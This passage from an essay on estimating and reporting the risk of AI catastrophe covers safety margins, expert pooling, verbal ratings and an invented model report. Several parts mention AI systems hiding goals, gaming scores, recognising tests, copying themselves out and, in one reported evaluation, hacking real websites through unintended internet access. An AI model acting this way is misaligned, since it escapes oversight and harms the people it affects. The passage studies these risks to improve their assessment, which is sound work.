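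OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, but says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used the spare computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is. None of these explanations involves a new architecture, so an estimator can't assume that a trend will hold as long as the architecture stays the same.

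The measure also failed to reflect some improvements during the years when it hardly changed. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on it. In between, developers taught models to reason step by step, which OpenAI says greatly increased their abilities without lowering their perplexity. Kaplan (2026) similarly notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Someone who judged similarity by log-perplexity alone would have treated GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as nearly the same system.

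OpenAI expects models with a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 to have further transformative abilities, but says it doesn't know what they will be. It also expects the main current methods of checking alignment to work less well, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. If OpenAI is right, results from today's tests should carry over less well to its next models, whatever their architecture.

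### Margins for new spacecraft and rules for similar models

Spacecraft engineers have long had to decide how much to trust calculations about a design that has never flown. NASA adds a margin to the calculated risk to cover risks that analysts have missed or underrated. If the highest acceptable risk of losing the crew is 1 in 100 and the margin is three times the calculated risk, the calculated risk has to be below 1 in 400. NASA's guidance lists complexity, new technology and pressure to save time or money as reasons to expect more hidden risk. To help set the size of the margin, Allan Benjamin, Homayoon Dezfuli and Chris Everett reviewed some 60 years of experience with spacecraft, reactors and aircraft in *Developing probabilistic safety performance margins for unknown and underappreciated risks* (2016).

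The Space Shuttle shows how large the hidden part of a risk can be. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. Near the end of the programme, Teri Hamlin and colleagues at NASA used three decades of flight experience to recalculate the risk of earlier missions in *Shuttle Risk Progression*. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. Someone who had calculated 1 in 90 before the first launch would have needed to add a margin of eight times that risk to reach the recalculated 1 in 10.

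Challenger broke up on the 25th shuttle flight. If the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of completing the first 24 safely was 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, so either NASA was lucky or the recalculated figure is somewhat too high. Hamlin and colleagues also found that the risk hardly fell over those flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after accidents had made those causes obvious. A run of successes with a new design doesn't show that its hidden risks are going away. With AI, an estimator can't count on an accident that reveals the causes and leaves people time to fix them.

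The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, includes a test of similarity. For a given risk, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model, and can then skip some checks, such as independent external evaluation. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have passed the full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's architecture, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

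The new model must then meet three further conditions. The developer must not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant tests of ability. There must also be no known difference in architecture, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that the developer could reasonably foresee increasing the risk.

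The limit on test scores is the strictest of these conditions, and it should exclude most models that advance the state of the art. The conditions about foresight are easier to meet when the architecture is new, because if nobody understands what a design tends to learn, nobody can foresee a particular way it would increase the risk. A careful developer could still treat an unfamiliar architecture as a reasonable ground for concern in itself. A stricter rule would require positive evidence of similarity, for example that small versions of both designs, trained many times on the same data, learn much the same functions.

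## Reporting the estimate

Most people who use a catastrophe estimate never see the list of hypotheses behind it, so what they learn about the unlisted possibilities depends on the form of the report. Suppose an estimator has assessed a new AI system. The hypotheses on the list carry 0.8 of the weight and together give a 2% chance of catastrophe. The remainder carries the other 0.2, and the estimator can say only that the chance of catastrophe there is between 0 and 50%. The total is at least

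0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6%

and at most

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%.

The estimator could report this in at least five ways.

| Form | Possible wording | What it tells a decision-maker about the unlisted possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | "6.6%" | nothing, although the figure assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe in the remainder |
| Number conditional on a list | "2%, if one of these hypotheses is true" | that the figure leaves them out, but not how much weight they have |
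| Interval | "1.6% to 11.6%" | how much they could add, if the estimator explains that they cause most of the width |
| Verbal rating | "low" | nothing |
| Refusal to quantify | "nobody can put a number on this" | that they may matter, but not how much |

The conditional estimate of 2% is accurate, but a careless summary can easily drop the condition and report only "2%". Egon Pearson warned statisticians about this mistake in 1962.

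The precision a report needs depends on its purpose. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish between predicting catastrophes, deciding which to work on first, and helping different groups to cooperate. Only prediction strictly requires a number. An official ranking two risks needs to know only which is more probable, and groups can often cooperate once they agree on an upper or lower bound. Someone who refuses to quantify a risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor do for policy, can still describe the causes of a catastrophe and how they interact, but that description won't show whether the risk is large enough to justify an expensive precaution.

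### The case for a single number

A government has to either approve the system or block it, and an interval may not settle which it should do. Suppose it blocks any system with a risk above 5%. The developer can quote the interval's lower end, 1.6%, while opponents quote its upper end, 11.6%, and both are quoting the report correctly. An interval from 0 to 100% would be compatible with any decision. Reporting a single number prevents this because the estimator has to commit to a view of the remainder.

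Readers often turn an interval into a single number. Rowe and Beard describe policymakers and journalists taking the middle or one end of a range as the prediction. Others conclude from a wide range that so little is known that they can ignore the risk. One published estimate put the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%, with 90% confidence. Rowe and Beard argue that such a high upper end is a reason to pay more attention to the risk. They are surely right, but an estimator can't count on readers to agree.

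The philosopher Adam Elga has a more general argument for single numbers, which we can adapt to this interval. Someone offers you two bets on an event whose probability you put between 1.6% and 11.6%. Bet A loses £90 if the event happens and wins £10 if it doesn't. Bet B wins £110 if the event happens and loses £5 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit, of £20 if the event happens and £5 if it doesn't. But A has a negative expected value at 11.6%, and B has one at 1.6%, so a cautious person who considers them separately may turn down both. With any single probability, at least one of the bets has a positive expected value. A person with an interval can still notice that taking both guarantees a profit, but this is harder when the second offer comes as a surprise or goes to a different department.

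These are good reasons to use a single number when making a decision, but weaker reasons to report only that number. The estimator can also report the interval and the assumption that turns it into a number. With a 5% limit, the decision depends on whether the chance of catastrophe in the remainder is above 17%, since 1.6% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%. The government and the developer can then argue about whether it is, which they could not have known to do from "6.6%" or "1.6% to 11.6%" alone.

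### A die with three unseen faces

In May 2026, Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed reporting more than one quantity. If you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you can answer three different questions about the next roll.

Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, of which one has a star and two are blank. Your belief that you will roll a star, in the technical sense of the strength of the evidence for a claim, is 1/6, because one face in six certainly has a star. The plausibility of a star is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Two faces are certainly blank and the other four could have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. A reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

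Lohn records all this in a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. The die has the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and the probability is

C / (C + N) = (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3.

The belief and the plausibility follow from what you have seen, but the probability also requires an assumption about the unseen faces. The formula assumes that stars are as common on the unseen faces as on the seen ones. If each unseen face is instead equally likely to have a star or be blank, the probability is 5/12, or about 42%.

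This assumption matters more for AI. If we know nothing about the remainder in the opening example, the triplet is [0.016, 0.784, 0.2], and the formula gives 0.016/0.8, or 2%, which is the same as the probability conditional on the list. Lohn's formula therefore treats the unlisted possibilities as if they were as dangerous as the listed ones. An analyst who doesn't accept this should report the triplet without the probability.

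Triplets are most useful for finding out what someone meant by a number. An expert who puts extinction by 2100 at 25% might have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0]. This expert claims to know everything relevant and finds three times as much reason to expect survival as extinction. A second expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would also say 25%, but has almost no evidence either way. The plausibility of extinction is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. The second expert's 25% is also fragile, because moving just 0.001 from ignorance to certainty of catastrophe would raise it to 40%.

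A disagreement can look different once we know the triplets. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The sceptics could have the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups the questions that would settle whether their beliefs differed, but Lohn thinks they probably did, judging by the reasons the groups gave. The concerned group pointed to more intelligent species driving others extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

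Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, which takes little extra effort. Lohn thinks the answers could be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had less practice with them, or more accurate, because it can be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert is right. However, the ignorance figure combines unlisted possibilities with gaps in what we know about the listed ones, so an estimator still has to say how much of it comes from the unlisted ones.

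### Combining experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. To combine their estimates, an analyst must first decide how to treat the remaining 85% and 80%.

Lohn explains this choice with witnesses in a murder case. If Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard, we have 80% belief in his guilt. The other 20% is ignorance rather than evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness might still be right. If we treat both AI experts the same way, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. We remain ignorant only if both are unreliable, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. The combined belief in catastrophe is therefore 32%, and the plausibility is 100%.

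The experts may instead mean that they are 85% and 80% certain there will be no catastrophe. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence points to catastrophe and the other's to safety. Yager's rule counts conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other two weights by their sum, 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

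An analyst who trusts each expert only 30% can multiply C and N by 0.3 and assign the rest to ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which raises each expert's values to a power, multiplies the corresponding values together, and rescales the results. With two equally weighted experts, the power is one half.

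| What the experts mean | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | either rule | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, 30% trusted | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, 30% trusted | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, 30% trusted | logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

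Lohn warns that when experts conflict, belief and plausibility may not be the lowest and highest values that the probability could have. In the second row, reading them that way would make the probability exactly 4.2%, although neither expert went below 15%. That result is correct only if both experts began at 50% and their separate evidence brought them down to 15% and 20%. If they both began at 10%, each expert's evidence raised their estimate, and Bayes' theorem gives about 28% for the two together. The triplets don't include the experts' starting probabilities.

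Combining estimates that conflict severely can produce absurd results, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed with an example about medical diagnosis. In an AI version, one expert gives 99% to AI being safe and 1% to an AI takeover, while another gives 99% to catastrophic misuse by people and 1% to a takeover. Takeover is the only outcome to which both give any weight, and the product of their weights is 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else, so both the belief and the plausibility of a takeover become 100%. Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.01% and a plausibility of 100%, which is less wrong but hardly useful. Much of the problem arises because each expert gives zero to the outcome the other thinks most likely. If each moves one percentage point from their own most likely outcome to the other's, Dempster's rule gives a takeover only 0.5%. Anyone combining experts' estimates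 should therefore check whether an expert who gave an outcome zero had ruled it out or had never considered it.

### Words in place of numbers

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. That same month, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low". The two statements may be compatible, since Christiano's covers any AI that exists by late 2029 and Anthropic's covers one company's new model. Christiano's statement also improves on many percentages by giving an event and a period.

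Neither statement gives a probability, though, and what such words mean depends on the stakes. Most people would call a 10% chance of rain low and a 10% chance of an AI takeover high. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change deals with this by defining its terms, so that "very unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 10%. Rowe and Beard think defined terms can convey uncertainty without putting off policymakers the way a wide numerical range might.

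Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated four kinds of catastrophic risk in its summary without attaching percentages. It rated the risks from sabotage by AI models and from the production of known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the "very low" rating for automated research. METR is an independent evaluator and had access to some unpublished material. An outsider with only the rating could hardly have challenged it, since it is unclear what evidence would contradict "very low".

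Anthropic's rating for misalignment, the risk that its models act against their developers' intentions, has risen since then.

| 2026 | Subject | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | sabotage, mainly by Claude Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August | misalignment in high-stakes settings | low |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | low |

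In April the risk had risen, but apparently not enough for the next higher rating, so Anthropic added a comparison. A changelog from Anthropic (2026) shows how easy it is to get such words wrong. The summary of its document on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 first called the alignment risk "low", and on 25 June the company corrected this to "very low" to match the main text. Two months later, the official rating was "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In its document on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that the new rating reflects increased uncertainty after those incidents.

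The rating went up because Anthropic became less sure, which is a good reason to raise it. But "low" could also describe a risk that people understand well and know to be modest. In Lohn's notation, [0.01, 0.98, 0.01] and [0.001, 0.5, 0.499] might both be called low, but a government should treat them very differently.

The August rating also depends on which pathways to catastrophe Anthropic left off its list. Anthropic defines the risk as total expected harm, so "low" rates probability and severity together. It considers eight pathways, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or poisoning the training data of its successors, and claims that this threat modelling is sufficient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the list useful but objects that ruling out these eight pathways does not rule out others. Anthropic had already worked out how to handle these eight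 in particular, so they are not a fair sample of all the pathways.

Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem outside its list. In one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Other companies' ratings may measure something other than probability. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "High" and "Critical" are levels of capability. A model can reach "High" while its safeguards keep the chance of harm small, so comparing OpenAI's "High" with Anthropic's "low" would be a mistake.

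### What the EU Code asks for

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues, sets out how developers should identify and estimate risks. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Developers first list the risks that could come from the model, using the types of risk in an appendix to the Code. They must consider incidents, near misses, similar models and information from the AI Office, the EU body that receives their reports. They must also include certain risks that the Code specifies, such as loss of control. They then write scenarios for each risk, but the Code lets them decide what number and level of detail are appropriate.

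Developers must then estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk. The Code allows them to report a range of percentages with a range of damages in euros, "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", or a single score such as "moderate". They have to use state-of-the-art methods, so a label without supporting analysis shouldn't be enough. Still, two companies could both comply while reporting their estimates in forms that can't be compared.

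None of these measures requires developers to give weight to risks they failed to identify. Three others deal with the problem indirectly. Testing must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. When developers judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must apply a safety margin that reflects, among other things, the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The reactor studies provide this kind of evidence, and a developer could meet the requirement by reporting how often its own earlier lists missed something. Finally, each report to the AI Office must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

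The public may see much less than the AI Office does. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises the commitment as publishing shortened versions "as necessary". If a developer shortens its report by cutting the uncertainties and assumptions, readers will see the rating without knowing what it depends on.

### Recording understanding

A report can also describe how well the decision-maker understands the case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that companies release systems under time pressure and use AI to write safety documents, so a coherent document no longer shows that anyone understands it.

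They propose two records. The first, an Understanding Basis, justifies the safety argument by showing that it is internally consistent, rests on evidence, fits with outside knowledge, and uses simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision. They call such simplifications felicitous falsehoods. For example, treating a list of hypotheses as complete may be true enough if the unlisted ones could add only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, but not if they could add ten percentage points.

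The second record is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make a particular decision. It covers the decision, its framing, the system in its surroundings and the safety argument. The decision-maker must show that they can explain each of these, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

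Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were able to apply it to both, and searching for gaps led them to change the safety argument and even the system. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

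The list of what someone doesn't understand is useful because most reports contain no such list, but it covers only the gaps they know about, so it can't replace a remainder. The prediction tests might help more. If a decision-maker predicts a system's behaviour in 50 new situations and is badly surprised in 10, that is some evidence that the list of hypotheses is missing something important.

### A model report

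Here is how an estimator might report the example at the start of the section. Alder and the company that built it are invented, as is all the evidence.

> Alder is an AI system that writes and runs software for businesses. Using evidence available on 1 December 2026, the assessors estimate a 1.6% to 11.6% probability that, by 31 December 2031, Alder's actions, or the actions of people using it, will kill at least one million people. They do not prefer any value in the range. The range is wide mainly because of possibilities that nobody has described.

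| Hypothesis about Alder | Weight | Chance of the event | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the goals its developers intended, and nobody seeking mass harm gains control of it | 0.50 | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| It has the intended goals, but people seeking mass harm gain control of it | 0.06 | 5% | 0.3 points |
| It has learned to get high scores rather than do what its developers want | 0.20 | 2% | 0.4 points |
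| It has an unrelated goal and hides it | 0.04 | 20% | 0.8 points |
| All listed hypotheses | 0.80 | 2% | 1.6 points |
| Remainder | 0.20 | 0 to 50% | 0 to 10 points |

> A second team, which had not seen the list, examined 60 serious failures of the company's earlier systems. In 12 cases, or 20%, the cause was not on any list the company had at the time. The assessors used this share as the weight of the remainder, though it is a rough substitute because the earlier systems were less capable and none of the failures was catastrophic. The upper limit of 50% on the remainder's chance of catastrophe is a judgement. The assessors set it at two and a half times the highest chance on the list because nobody has prepared safeguards against a danger that nobody has described. Without this limit, the top of the range would be 21.6%. Readers who need a single number can choose a chance of catastrophe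 for the remainder, multiply it by 0.2 and add 1.6%. A chance of 10% gives a total of 3.6%, and 25% gives 6.6%. If tests show that Alder can recognise when people are testing it, the assessors will raise the weight of the hidden-goal hypothesis to 0.10 and lower that of the first hypothesis to 0.44, which would change the range to 2.8% to 12.8%. If Alder does something that every listed hypothesis made very improbable, they will reconsider the remainder. The estimate will no longer apply if the company retrains Alder or gives it control of physical equipment.

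The 20% is the weakest number here because it is the share of past failures that earlier lists missed, which isn't the same as the probability that this list omits the truth about Alder. But a reader can see where the figure came from and replace it. If the second team had found 24 unlisted causes instead of 12, the weight of the remainder would be 0.4, and scaling down the listed weights in proportion would give a range of 1.2% to 21.2%. The lower end falls because less weight is left for the known dangers, so a developer who quoted only that end could present a worse record of missed causes as an improvement.

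In Lohn's notation, the reported triplet is [0.016, 0.884, 0.1]. The ignorance is 0.1 rather than 0.2 because the 50% limit treats half of the remainder as certainty that the event won't happen. This is a strong claim about possibilities nobody has described, and a sceptical reader should probably challenge it first. An estimator could also check the range against Dung's upper and lower bounds, which come from separate lists of routes to catastrophe and ways of surviving.

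### Signs of a bad report

The easiest faults to spot are failing to state the event or the deadline, and giving the listed hypotheses weights that add up to 1, which leaves no probability for unlisted ones. If unlisted hypotheses could add ten percentage points, an estimate of "3.27%" is more precise than the evidence allows, and so is a narrow interval from a simulation that varied only the listed hypotheses.

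Readers should compare the summary with the main text, because summaries often omit conditions such as "on the pathways we considered". They should also ask whether the tests could have found what the report says is absent. "We saw no sign of hidden goals" is reassuring only if a system with hidden goals would probably have shown some sign, and a system that can recognise tests might not have shown any.

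A good report explains any change in its rating or in how the rating is defined. If it states only that the risk remains acceptable, the definition of "acceptable" may have changed without readers knowing.

Some faults in an estimate appear only when one asks how the assessors made it. If the people who wrote the list also estimated the remainder, they have judged their own thoroughness. If they describe what would lower the estimate but nothing that would raise it, they may have decided on the answer in advance. The same suspicion applies to a campaign group whose estimate only ever goes up. It also helps to ask for the assessors' previous list and check it against what has happened since. An estimator who has kept no earlier lists can't show how often those lists were incomplete, and has little basis for saying that the remainder is small.
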